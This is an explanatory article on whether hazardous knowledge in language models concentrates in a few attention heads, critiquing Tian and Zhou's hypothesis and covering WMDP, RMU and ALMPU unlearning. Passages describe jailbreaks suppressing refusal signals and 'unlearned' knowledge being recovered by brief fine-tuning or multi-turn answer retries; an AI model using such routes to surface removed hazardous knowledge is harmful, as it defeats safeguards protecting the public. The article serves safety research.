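# Is harmful knowledge concentrated in a few attention heads? The bottleneck-head hypothesis in language models

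## What are attention heads, and what is meant by harmful knowledge?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Nearly all current models use the transformer design, a stack of similar layers. Each layer contains a number of attention heads, small units that work in parallel and copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Models learn a lot of factual knowledge from the huge collections of text they are trained on, and some of it could help a person make a weapon or break into a computer system. Jingyuan Tian and Xiaofei Zhou proposed the bottleneck-head hypothesis in a 2026 paper on removing such knowledge. According to the hypothesis, harmful content passes mainly through a few of the heads.

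### One token through one layer

When a language model processes the unfinished sentence "The mitochondrion is the powerhouse of the", it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, at the position of the last token, "the". The vector starts as an embedding, a fixed list that the model learned for that token, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It is hundreds of numbers long in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones.

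A head first computes how much to copy from each token. It multiplies the vector at the current position by a learned matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the vector at each position so far by another learned matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of the query with a key is a number that is large when the two vectors point the same way. A function called softmax then turns these numbers into positive weights that sum to one. In the example, some head might put a weight of 0.7 on "powerhouse" and 0.2 on "mitochondrion", and spread the remaining 0.1 over the other tokens.

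The copying itself uses two more matrices. $W_V$ turns the vector at each position into a value, the head takes the weighted sum of the values, and $W_O$, the output projection, stretches the result back to the width of the residual stream. With $x_j$ for the vector at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ for the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the head's output is

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

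The model adds this output to the residual stream at "the", which now carries some of the information from "powerhouse". Elhage and colleagues stress that the head's two jobs are separable. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where the information comes from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and in what form. The channel is also narrow, often only 64 or 128 dimensions.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer comes next. It processes each position separately, so it cannot move information between tokens. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, typically four times the width of the residual stream, applies a non-linear function, and adds the result back to the stream. Researchers have long regarded the MLP layers as the main store of facts. In this view, heads bring "mitochondrion" and "powerhouse" to the last position, and an MLP layer supplies "cell". After the last layer,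 an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's best guess.

Why is it legitimate to talk about single heads at all? The usual description of attention stacks the results $r^1, r^2, \dots$ of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplies it by one big output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into blocks, one per head:

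$$\left[W_O^{1},\, W_O^{2},\, \dots\right]\begin{bmatrix} r^{1}\\ r^{2}\\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \sum_h W_O^{h}\, r^{h}$$

By block multiplication, a layer's attention output is exactly a sum with one term per head, so an experimenter can delete one term without changing the others in that layer. But the MLP layer that follows is non-linear, and later heads take the altered residual stream as input, so deleting two heads together can do more or less damage than the sum of the damage from deleting each separately.

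### Removing a head, reading a layer

Deleting a term in this way is called ablation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest version, setting a head's output to zero, and measures the head's importance for a test by the resulting drop in accuracy. If a model scores 60% intact and 45% without the head, the head's importance is 15 points. Other researchers replace the output with its average over many texts, or with the head's output on a different input, because an all-zero output may be unlike anything the later layers received in training.

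A drop in test performance after ablating a head shows that the model needs the head for the test, but not that the head is enough on its own. When Bair and colleagues kept the heads that mattered most for a task and ablated most of the others, performance was poor.

The logit lens, introduced in 2020, inspects a model without altering it. It multiplies the residual stream after a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as though that layer were the last. If "cell" is already the top prediction two thirds of the way through the layers, the answer is present there in a form the output can use. Applied to the output of a single head, which has the same width, the method shows which tokens that head makes more likely. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gives no plausible predictions for two families of open models, BLOOM and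 GPT Neo. It also reports that the results are hard to interpret even where the method seems to work, since middle layers may represent the same feature differently from the last one. The paper's remedy is to train a small translator for each layer. If the plain logit lens fails to show a fact, that is therefore weak evidence that the fact is missing.

### What WMDP measures

Harmful, or hazardous, knowledge means information in a model that would help someone cause serious harm. It is difficult to measure directly because a public exam on how to make weapons would itself be a hazard. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead measures it indirectly with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. There are 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408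 on chemistry.

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is textbook material, such as the fact that mitochondria are the powerhouse of the cell, and the highest is working instructions for a weapon. WMDP's questions come from the middle level and cover knowledge that precedes, is closely related to, or is a component of the dangerous knowledge. The biology set includes specialist virology, the history of bioweapons, and published research on making pathogens more transmissible. The chemistry set runs from general properties of compounds through synthesis and purification to deployment, and the cybersecurity set follows the stages of an attack. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

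Li and colleagues had one direct check on whether the public questions are a good proxy for harmful knowledge. They ran Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Its accuracy on these was close to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after they tried to remove the knowledge. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one model and one subject.

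A low WMDP score is more informative than a high one, because a model that fails probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with a harmful task, while a model that passes may still be unable to combine the facts into a plan. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which still uses the chemistry questions, warns that they do not test whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation or could use the knowledge in a multistep task. *SciHazard* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, criticizes WMDP for testing only recall. That criticism seems fair for biology and chemistry but less fair for cybersecurity, where about 880 of the 1,987 questions fall under reviewing assembly code or functions and dissecting network packets. A head that matters for those questions may be involved more in reading code than in recalling stored facts.

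*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes WMDP's biology set as knowledge that is "biothreat-related yet harmless". It also introduces versions of the set designed to stop models from exploiting shortcuts in the multiple-choice format. *Token Buncher* (2025) calls a significant portion of WMDP benign specialist knowledge, which people may want for study or defence. Findings about "harmful knowledge" in this literature are therefore nearly always about advanced, dual-use science and security.

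*ICCU* (2026) points out that WMDP's subject matter overlaps heavily with models' training text, so researchers can test removal methods on off-the-shelf models without first training them on the material. Scores have risen since 2024, when Li and colleagues measured 82.2% on biology and 64.7% on chemistry for GPT-4, which they treated as an upper bound. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 86.4% and 76.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone can download.

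### Knowing, recognising and refusing

"Harmful" can refer to three things in a model, and much confusion comes from mixing them up. The first is hazardous facts stored in the model. The second is recognition of harmful requests, meaning that the model's internal vectors differ between harmful and harmless requests. The third is refusal of harmful requests.

WMDP measures what a model knows and barely tests whether it refuses. When the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* compared four models on the biology and chemistry questions, three never refused, and the fourth, gpt-oss-120b, refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry ones. According to *Token Buncher*, WMDP questions do not generally count as harmful queries, and the paper had to rewrite them with malicious contexts before using them to study harmful behaviour.

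Recognising that a request is harmful is also distinct from refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the residual stream of three chat models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. At the end of the instruction, the vectors clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. At the last formatting token, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

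To check that this was more than correlation, the researchers extracted a "harmfulness direction" and a "refusal direction", each an average difference between two groups of vectors. They then added one direction at a time to the stream as the model ran. The prompts were harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answers no. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes, while adding the refusal direction left it at no. Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into complying, weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely in place.

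An attention head that refusals depend on, often called a safety head, does not necessarily carry hazardous facts. Ablating it could make a model refuse less often without adding to its hazardous knowledge.

### Unlearning, and why a location would help

Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves the harmful knowledge in the model, where a jailbreak can still extract it. Unlearning aims to remove that knowledge and keep the rest. Pan and Wang (2026) define the ideal result formally in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the training data and $\mathcal{D}_f$ the part to forget. The ideal unlearned model would behave like one trained from scratch on $\mathcal{D}$ without $\mathcal{D}_f$, but producing it would take a fraction of the computation.

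Nobody has a full list of the training documents that give a model hazardous knowledge, so methods for removing it use two samples of text instead. The forget set covers the unwanted subject, and the retain set covers text on which the model should stay the same. Li and colleagues made their biology forget set from the scientific papers behind the WMDP questions and used Wikipedia text as the retain set. The method never trains on the questions themselves.

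Their method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), changes the weights so as to reduce the sum of two penalties. It picks a layer $\ell$, and a random vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length one that stays fixed throughout. Write $M(t)$ for the original model's activations at layer $\ell$ on token $t$, and $M'(t)$ for those of the model under edit. Then, averaging over tokens,

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert M'(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2}_{\text{forget loss}} \;+\; \alpha\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert M'(t) - M(t)\rVert^2}_{\text{retain loss}}$$

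The forget loss pushes the activations on hazardous text towards the same meaningless vector, scaled up by $c$ so that later layers can extract little useful information from it. The retain loss keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two losses. RMU updates weights only in layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it.

The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after RMU for the three models Li and colleagues treated. MMLU is a broad exam in 57 subjects, used here to check whether RMU also harmed the models' general knowledge.

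| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the edited model's activations, recovered the answers with accuracy only slightly better than chance. But when the researchers fine-tuned an edited model on the cybersecurity forget set, its performance came back. They conceded that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it.

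Later work bears out the worry, though results differ by editing method. Pan and Wang told edited models that their first answer was wrong, removed that option, and let them choose again. Guessing would score about 50% under this procedure. A Llama model edited with gradient ascent, a cruder method that trains a model to do badly on the forget set, went from 25% to 76%, so much of the "forgotten" biology was still there. The RMU version reached only 54%, but after a dialogue containing WMDP questions, its MMLU score fell from 55% to 23%, which is below chance. Pan and Wang interpret its apparent robustness as rigidity rather than erasure. O'Brien and colleagues avoided the problem by filtering the biology out of the data before training, and their models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biothreat text. This approach can't be used on a model that has already been trained.

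Overall MMLU scores changed little, but scores in some subjects fell sharply. Zephyr-7B's score fell from 52.4% to 25.9% in virology, which is about the level of random guessing, and from 65% to 45% in computer security. The model would therefore be less useful to ordinary virology students as well as to would-be attackers. This is the practical reason for trying to locate hazardous knowledge. If it depended on a few components, an editor could change those and leave the rest of the model intact.

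Bair and colleagues offer some support for the hypothesis. They found that zeroing as few as five heads cut performance on a chosen task by up to 60% and left unrelated tasks largely intact. But their tasks were mathematics, coding, swearing and rhyming, and they excluded behaviour that rests solely on factual knowledge. Li and colleagues confined RMU's edits to the MLP layers, reasoning that these encode a model's knowledge, and left the attention heads' weights unchanged.

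## What exactly does the bottleneck-head hypothesis claim?

Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, give the hypothesis once in words and once as an inequality. In words, harmful knowledge is "concentrated in specific attention heads that serve as bottlenecks for harmful content processing". For the inequality, let $H$ be the set of all heads in the model, and let $f_h(x)$ be the "activation magnitude" of head $h$ when the model processes a text $x$. Tian and Zhou hypothesise that for harmful text, which they take from the forget set, there is a subset $H^*$ of the heads such that

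$$\sum_{h \in H^*} f_h(x) \;\gg\; \sum_{h \in H \setminus H^*} f_h(x)$$

The left side adds up the activity of the heads in the subset, the right side adds up the activity of all the others, and the sign between them means "much greater than".

As written, the inequality is very easy to satisfy because it doesn't limit the size of $H^*$. If a model had 1,024 equally active heads, any 931 of them would outweigh the other 93 tenfold, even with no concentration at all. The claim is informative only if $H^*$ is small, which Tian and Zhou clearly intend but the formula doesn't require.

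"Activation magnitude" also needs a definition. The most natural reading is the length of the head's output vector, but the definition would still have to specify at which token, and whether before or after the output projection $W_O$. It can't mean attention weights, because every head's weights sum to one at every token, so twenty heads could never have a larger total than a thousand heads.

The lengths of value vectors also differ from layer to layer, which makes them hard to compare. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an example from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, where a value vector of length 1.0 may belong to the largest head in the first layer and to the smallest head in the last. A plain sum over the whole model would probably favour heads in late layers, whatever the text was about. Sandoval-Segura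 and colleagues correct for this by dividing each head's score by the average for its layer, but the inequality doesn't include this step.

### The support that Tian and Zhou cite

Tian and Zhou write that research on knowledge editing (changing particular facts in a trained model) supports their hypothesis, but the paper they cite, *LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024), is about fine-tuning. LoFiT adapts a model to a new task by changing the outputs of a few heads, typically 3% of them, and leaving all the original weights unchanged. Yin and colleagues tested it mainly on resisting common misconceptions, working out family relationships, and reasoning from counterfactual statements. None of their tasks involved hazardous knowledge.

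The counterfactual task comes closest to editing, but the researchers put the altered fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and asked a follow-up question. The model had to reason from the fact in the prompt, so the experiment didn't locate a stored fact.

LoFiT shows that the choice of heads matters, but only modestly. On those three tasks and three models, accuracy averaged about 38% without tuning, 69.4% when Yin and colleagues tuned randomly chosen heads, and 73.4% when they tuned the same number of heads selected by LoFiT. Tuning random heads therefore gave almost nine tenths of the improvement. The heads that LoFiT selected for different tasks overlapped only mildly, which suggests some specialisation. On the family-relations task, however, heads selected for another task did about as well as those selected for it.

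On commonsense and mathematics questions, LoFiT did slightly worse than two methods that adjust more of the model. Yin and colleagues conjecture that these questions require the model to recall memorised knowledge of the world, and that changing more parameters helps with this more than localisation does. A hypothesis about hazardous facts also concerns the recall of memorised knowledge, so their conjecture gives a reason to expect less concentration, which counts against Tian and Zhou's use of the paper.

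### Four claims in one sentence

The sentence about bottlenecks can mean at least four things, and Tian and Zhou move between them. The inequality is about how active the heads are. Elsewhere they call the same heads the "most sensitive" and the "most critical" ones, and they take the pattern of scores as showing how models represent harmful knowledge. The four claims are:

1. *Activity*: on harmful text, these heads produce larger outputs than other heads.
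2. *Sensitivity*: small changes to these heads' outputs alter the model's predictions on harmful text more than small changes to other heads do.
3. *Necessity*: without these heads, the model cannot give the hazardous answer.
4. *Storage*: the weights of these heads hold the hazardous facts.

Activity and sensitivity come apart in a simple calculation. Suppose an experimenter multiplies each coordinate $z_k$ of a head's output at some token by $1 + a_k$, starting from $a_k = 0$. If $L$ is the model's loss, the number that measures how badly it predicts the text, then

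$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_k} = z_k\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}$$

The first factor on the right is the size of the output, and the second is how strongly the loss responds to it. A very active head can have little effect on the predictions if it writes a long vector in a direction that later layers barely use, while a head with a short output can have a larger effect if its direction matters. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also point out that large contributions from two heads in the same layer can sum to zero.

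There is some evidence that models can mostly do without their least active heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues zeroed these heads in 14 models as they answered MMLU questions, choosing the heads afresh for each input. With the best measure of activity for each model, they could remove 12% of the heads on average and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. The measure that most often worked best was the length of the head's output relative to its layer. These results don't show that the most active heads are the ones a model most needs.

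Sensitivity to a head does not establish that the head is necessary either. *HydraHead* (2026), a paper on scoring heads to redesign attention layers, warns that removing one head can understate its role because a backup head compensates. A head can also be necessary even when the model is not sensitive to small changes in it. If the model is almost certain of an answer, changing the head slightly may have no effect, while removing it loses the answer.

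The claim that a head stores knowledge is the least connected to the hypothesis's other claims. A model may need a head to answer a question because the head fetches a fact that an MLP layer stores. Or the head might only move the letter of the chosen option to the end of a multiple-choice question, in which case removing it would ruin the model's score on a history exam as well as on WMDP. Conversely, a head could store a fact that the model also stores elsewhere, and the model could then answer without that head.

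The only strict implication is that necessity and sensitivity each require a head to have some activity. If a head's output is already zero, rescaling it changes nothing, and neither does removing it, if removal means setting the output to zero. But neither property requires anything close to the dominance in the inequality. Even if the inequality were true, it would not establish any of the other three claims. Tian and Zhou chose their heads by a sensitivity score, so their choice doesn't test the inequality.

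The difference matters for unlearning. If the heads store the facts, rewriting their weights can remove the facts. If the heads are only necessary for producing the answer, disabling them blocks the answer but leaves the facts in the model, and a little further training might let the model retrieve them another way. If the heads are merely the most active, there is no particular reason to edit them.

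### What "bottleneck" adds to "concentrated"

Concentration means that a few heads account for most of some total. Those heads are a bottleneck only if there is no other route around them. If a motorway carries nine tenths of the traffic between two towns and an empty road runs beside it, traffic is concentrated on the motorway, but drivers can still take the other road when the motorway closes.

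Elhage and colleagues call a vector inside the model a bottleneck activation if it is a lower-dimensional intermediate between two higher-dimensional ones. The residual stream is a bottleneck in this sense because the wider MLP layers can pass information to each other only through it. The value vector of every attention head is also a bottleneck. The definition depends only on the model's architecture, so it applies to every head whether the text is about recipes or virology.

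Tian and Zhou need the stronger claim that harmful content has to go through particular heads. This is hard to assume given the transformer's design. If one head stops working, the residual stream still carries information past it, the other heads in the layer still run, and later layers may copy the same information from the same tokens. Elhage and colleagues note that a model will sometimes dedicate an additional head to the same attention pattern.

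None of this rules out bottlenecks, since a model could still have learned to rely on one route. But calling a head a bottleneck means that it is necessary and has no backup, and measuring its activity can't establish that. A bottleneck also doesn't have to be very active. A head could write a short vector on hazardous text and still be the only route for a piece of information the answer depends on. The inequality would leave that head out of $H^*$, even though it would be a true bottleneck.

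It is also unclear whether the claim is about each head or the whole set. If two heads can replace each other, the model can do without either one, but not without both. The phrase "specific attention heads that serve as bottlenecks" suggests individual heads, while the inequality sums over the set. The claim about the set is weaker and more plausible.

### The inequality in a model with 1,024 heads

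Tian and Zhou ran their experiments on Zephyr-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads. Suppose 20 are bottleneck heads. The other 1,004 outnumber them about 50 to 1, so the bottleneck heads must be, on average, about 50 times as active as the others for the two groups' total activity to be equal. If "much greater" means ten times greater, the factor is about 500.

A heatmap of head scores is a poor guide to whether a model comes close to this. Two simple measures are better, and they need only a score $s_i \ge 0$ for each of the $N$ heads. The top-$k$ share is the fraction of the total score that belongs to the $k$ highest-scoring heads. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) uses a measure of this kind with $k = 1$ on small transformers that do addition, ranking the heads by the size of their contribution to the correct answer. At positions that involve a carry, the top head's share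 rose to 0.57 when the researchers narrowed the MLP layers, and to 0.63 when they split those layers into parts and ran only some of them for each token. So a change elsewhere in the architecture can make attention more concentrated even when the task stays the same.

The top-$k$ share depends on the choice of $k$. The effective number of heads avoids that:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^2}$$

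If all $N$ heads have the same score, $N_{\text{eff}}$ equals $N$. If one head has the whole total, it equals 1.

In an invented case, 20 heads score 0.30 and the other 1,004 score 0.02. The 20 heads add up to 6.0 and the others to 20.08, so the supposed bottlenecks hold 23% of the total. The inequality is reversed, with the other heads' sum more than three times as large. The sum of the squares is 2.20, so the effective number of heads is $26.08^2 / 2.20$, or about 309. Yet a heatmap of these scores would look like strong support for the hypothesis, because it would show 20 dark cells on an almost blank background. (The colour scale on Tian and Zhou's heatmap of sensitivity scores runs from 0 to 0.30.)

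The table sets this case beside an even spread and the two thresholds from the start of the example.

| Pattern over 1,024 heads | Score of each of the 20, relative to each other head | Share of the 20 | Effective number of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 1 | 2% | 1,024 |
| 0.30 against 0.02 | 15 | 23% | 309 |
| Two sides equal | 50 | 50% | 78 |
| The 20 ahead tenfold | 502 | 91% | 24 |

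The answer also depends on the definition of magnitude, which Tian and Zhou left open. Suppose the scores in the example are lengths, and we instead measure activity by squared length, as engineers do when they compute the energy of a signal. Then the 20 heads contribute 1.80 and all the others 0.40. The share of the 20 jumps from 23% to 82% even though the model is the same, and the inequality holds by more than four to one. A report that a few heads "dominate" is hard to interpret unless it includes the score, the way of adding scores up, and the number of heads.

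### Why uneven scores are weak evidence

Under a perfectly even spread, each head would account for about 0.1% of the total, and any 20 for 2%. No trained model has scores spread this evenly, so showing that the scores are uneven is only weak evidence for the hypothesis. Picking the top heads after seeing the scores also inflates their share. If 1,024 scores were drawn at random from an exponential distribution, a standard model for quantities that are often small and occasionally large, the top 20 would hold nearly 10% of the total on average, about five times the even share, and the effective number would be around 512.

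*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) measured how unevenly attention is spread across heads on harmless text. It surveyed all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B was fine-tuned, on passages from four old novels. The survey excluded attention to "sinks", tokens such as the first one, where a head puts its weight when it has nothing useful to copy. Sinks took up 60% of all attention. Of the rest, 323 heads accounted for half, 619 for 80%, and 860 for 95%. With an even spread, the numbers would have been 512, 819 and 973.

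This is clearly uneven, but twenty heads come nowhere near outweighing a thousand. That shouldn't count against Tian and Zhou, though, because attention can't be that concentrated. Each head has only one unit of attention at each token, and the average head has 0.4 left after attention to the sinks is subtracted. Twenty heads could therefore account for at most about 5% of what Oskin measured. Output lengths have no such limit and could be much more concentrated. Oskin's survey is more useful for showing that some heads are much more active than others even on novels, which contain no bioweapons research.

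Other harmless tasks show the same pattern. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) recounts that by 2019 researchers had found that heads specialise in particular linguistic relations and that many can be pruned with little loss of performance. In *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025), researchers trained a classifier to tell from the heads' attention whether a model was using the context in its prompt. The same heads, about 5% of the total, consistently had by far the largest coefficients across 100 random seeds. A heatmap of these coefficients would look impressive, although the task has nothing to do with hazard. The pattern also varied between models. On a Mistral model, the vast majority of heads did well at the task when the researchers used them one at a time.

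Which heads stand out depends on the score used. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared 12 ways of identifying inactive heads in Llama-3.1-8B, each set to pick out about 10% of the heads. Even for the two most similar lists, only 58% of the heads on either list were on both. In another model, a score based on attention to the first token placed the inactive heads mainly in later layers on MMLU, but largely in early layers on a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. A score based on the length of each head's output vector gave stable results across the same datasets. Where a researcher finds concentration can therefore depend as much on the scoring method as on the subject of the text.

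Scores vary across heads on nearly any input, so we would expect uneven scores on hazardous text whether or not the hypothesis is true. It would be more informative to find that the heads that score high on hazardous text do not also score high on comparable harmless text. The inequality does not include this comparison, so a head that scores high on all text would qualify for $H^*$.

The harmless text also has to match the harmful text in subject and style. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on Llama-2-7B in which the effect of zeroing a head on the loss could differ between text from Wikipedia and text from GitHub, a site for computer code. If heads respond to the difference between prose and code, some will surely respond to the difference between a virology paper and an encyclopedia entry. To attribute the pattern to hazard, a researcher would have to compare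 the virology paper with harmless biology written in the same style.

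## What did the study that proposed the hypothesis find?

Tian and Zhou wanted to build a better unlearning method, and the bottleneck-head hypothesis was their reason for working on particular heads. Their method, Adaptive Localized Memory Perturbation Unlearning (ALMPU), builds on RMU and tries to fix two weaknesses they see in it. First, Li and colleagues chose RMU's layer by trying every layer from the third to the last and keeping the one that worked best, with no theory of why that layer should be the right one. Second, RMU's effect wears off when someone trains the edited model a little further.

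ALMPU first ranks the heads by a score, then runs RMU while disturbing the top-ranked heads, in the hope that the unlearning will also survive later disturbances. The evidence for the hypothesis is therefore indirect, consisting of the pattern of the scores and a comparison between disturbing the chosen heads and disturbing others.

### How ALMPU scores the heads

The first phase comes almost unchanged from LoFiT, the fine-tuning method of Yin and colleagues. The model's own weights stay frozen. Each head $h$ gets a new vector $A_h$ of scaling factors, one for each coordinate of its output $z_h$, and at every token the output becomes

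$$z_h \leftarrow (1 + A_h) \odot z_h$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. The factors start close to zero, so at first the model behaves almost as before. Training then adjusts them on the forget set to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{selection}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_h \lVert A_h \rVert_1$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model predicts the next token badly. The second is an L1 penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of all the factors. After training, a head's score is the length of its vector, $\lVert A_h \rVert_2$, and the $K$ heads with the highest scores go on to the second phase.

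This training makes the model *better* at predicting hazardous text. A head scores high if rescaling it improves those predictions, which is different from the model already relying on the head. Yin and colleagues describe a large score as a sign that "a stronger intervention is needed" at the head, while Tian and Zhou interpret it as the head's importance for processing harmful knowledge. But a head that already delivers hazardous facts at exactly the right strength would rank last, because any rescaling would make the predictions worse and training would leave its factors at zero. The score also ignores sign, so a head that interferes with predicting the text, and that training turns down, can score as high as one that training turns up.

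The forget set also complicates the result, because it consists of scientific papers and the cross-entropy counts every token in them, including stock phrases. Li and colleagues also found Zephyr-7B hard to fine-tune on raw documents because it is a chat model. Some of the rescaling may just make it behave more like an ordinary text predictor.

The L1 penalty makes the scores look more concentrated than the effects behind them. To see why, take one scaling factor $A$ per head, and suppose that near zero the cross-entropy changes by $-gA + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2$, where $g > 0$ measures how much the model gains at first from turning the head up. Adding the penalty $\lambda |A|$ and minimising gives

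$$A^* = \max(g - \lambda,\, 0)$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, three heads with gains of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 get scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The top head has 42% of the total gain but 67% of the total score, and any head with a gain below 0.9 scores zero. Yin and colleagues included the penalty to get a short list of heads to tune. That is sensible for a fine-tuning method, but it means that a sparse heatmap is partly a product of $\lambda$. Tian and Zhou don't give their value of $\lambda$, and they cite the sparse distribution of high scores as validation of their approach.

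### What LoFiT showed about choosing heads

However, Yin and colleagues got approximately the same heads when they repeated the selection with a different random seed. They also compared the LoFiT score with methods other than random selection. Tuning heads picked by whole layers gave an average accuracy of about 67%, slightly worse than tuning random heads. Picking the heads whose outputs best predicted whether an answer was true gave 71.9%, a point and a half below picking them by the LoFiT score.

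On questions about common misconceptions, using heads selected for another task lowered performance by as much as 10 points, and on one model did worse than using random heads. This is the best support LoFiT offers for Tian and Zhou, because it shows that the score can reflect the subject of the training data, not only how useful a head is in general.

Two other results offer weaker support for the hypothesis. The selected heads clustered in neighbouring layers for every task and model, so clustering is not specific to hazardous text. Accuracy also kept rising as Yin and colleagues tuned more heads, levelling off only at 10% to 20% of the total, or about 100 to 200 heads in a model with 1,024. They suspect that a smaller set has too few adjustable numbers, so this result doesn't rule out a small set of important heads, but it isn't evidence for one either.

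### The cluster in layers 5 to 9

Tian and Zhou report that the high scores in Zephyr-7B cluster in layers 5 to 9, and they conclude that the processing of harmful knowledge is localised to specific stages of the computation. RMU, a quite different procedure, gives this conclusion some support because it edits layers 5 to 7 of the same model. The scores come from the model before any unlearning, so RMU's edits did not cause the overlap.

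But the agreement may simply reflect how many layers come after an early head. Rescaling a head in layer 6 changes the input of 25 later layers, compared with only one for a head in layer 30. Intervening on early heads may therefore be effective for any kind of text. RMU seems to benefit from the same effect, since Li and colleagues found that inflating the activations in earlier layers makes them hard for later layers to process.

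Scores on harmless biology would help separate the two explanations. Tian and Zhou did not compute them, although they had suitable text in the general biology papers collected by Li and colleagues, which are part of ALMPU's retain set in the second phase. There is reason to expect a good deal of overlap, since *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), which also works with Zephyr-7B, argues that harmful and benign samples activate highly shared regions of the model when the forget and retain texts are close in content.

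The heatmap is also hard to read. Its layer axis is labelled only from 0 to 14, although the model has 32 layers, and the paper doesn't specify how the scores are normalised. Readers can't tell from it how the heads in the second half of the model compare.

### Unlearning with the heads disturbed

In the second phase, ALMPU adds a learned vector $\delta_h$ to the output of each chosen head. For every batch of text it then takes two steps:

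1. It updates the model's weights to reduce the RMU loss.
2. It freezes the weights and adjusts the vectors $\delta_h$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{head}} = \lambda_{\text{mem}}\,\mathrm{MSE}\!\left(p_\theta,\, p_{\text{ref}}\right) + \lambda_{\text{reg}} \sum_h \lVert \delta_h \rVert_2^2$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the edited model's predictions on hazardous text, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's, and MSE is the mean squared difference between them. The second step simulates an attack by searching for a small change to the chosen heads that would restore the original model's predictions. The RMU step should then have to find weights that keep the knowledge suppressed despite that change, and Tian and Zhou expect such weights to hold up better against real retraining.

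How this works is unclear from the published description, in which the first step runs "without involving adversarial perturbations". If that is literally true, the vectors $\delta_h$ never influence the weights, and ALMPU would end with the same weights as RMU. The explanation makes sense only if the perturbations stay on during the RMU step. Even then, RMU's loss for this model depends on the activations at layer 7, so perturbing a head in layer 8 or 9, which runs later, can't change the loss or the update. Some heads in the supposed hotspot would therefore contribute nothing to the training, however much hazardous content went through them.

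### Results on WMDP's biology questions

Tian and Zhou measure success by the "unlearning effect", which is 100% minus accuracy. They say this accuracy is measured on the forget set, but they must mean the WMDP biology questions, since the forget set contains no questions. Zephyr-7B starts with an unlearning effect of 35.4% (an accuracy of 64.6%), and random guessing would score about 75%. To test robustness, they trained each edited model further on a small number of samples from the forget set. In the table, GA is gradient ascent, and GA-MP is gradient ascent with perturbations in all layers, without selecting heads.

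| Samples of further training | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMPU | 70.1 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 54.6 | 52.7 | 42.2 |
| RMU | 70.9 | 59.2 | 51.6 | 38.2 | 37.9 | 36.1 |
| GA | 72.1 | 46.5 | 39.2 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 36.4 |
| GA-MP | 68.4 | 55.3 | 47.0 | 40.5 | 39.9 | 37.4 |

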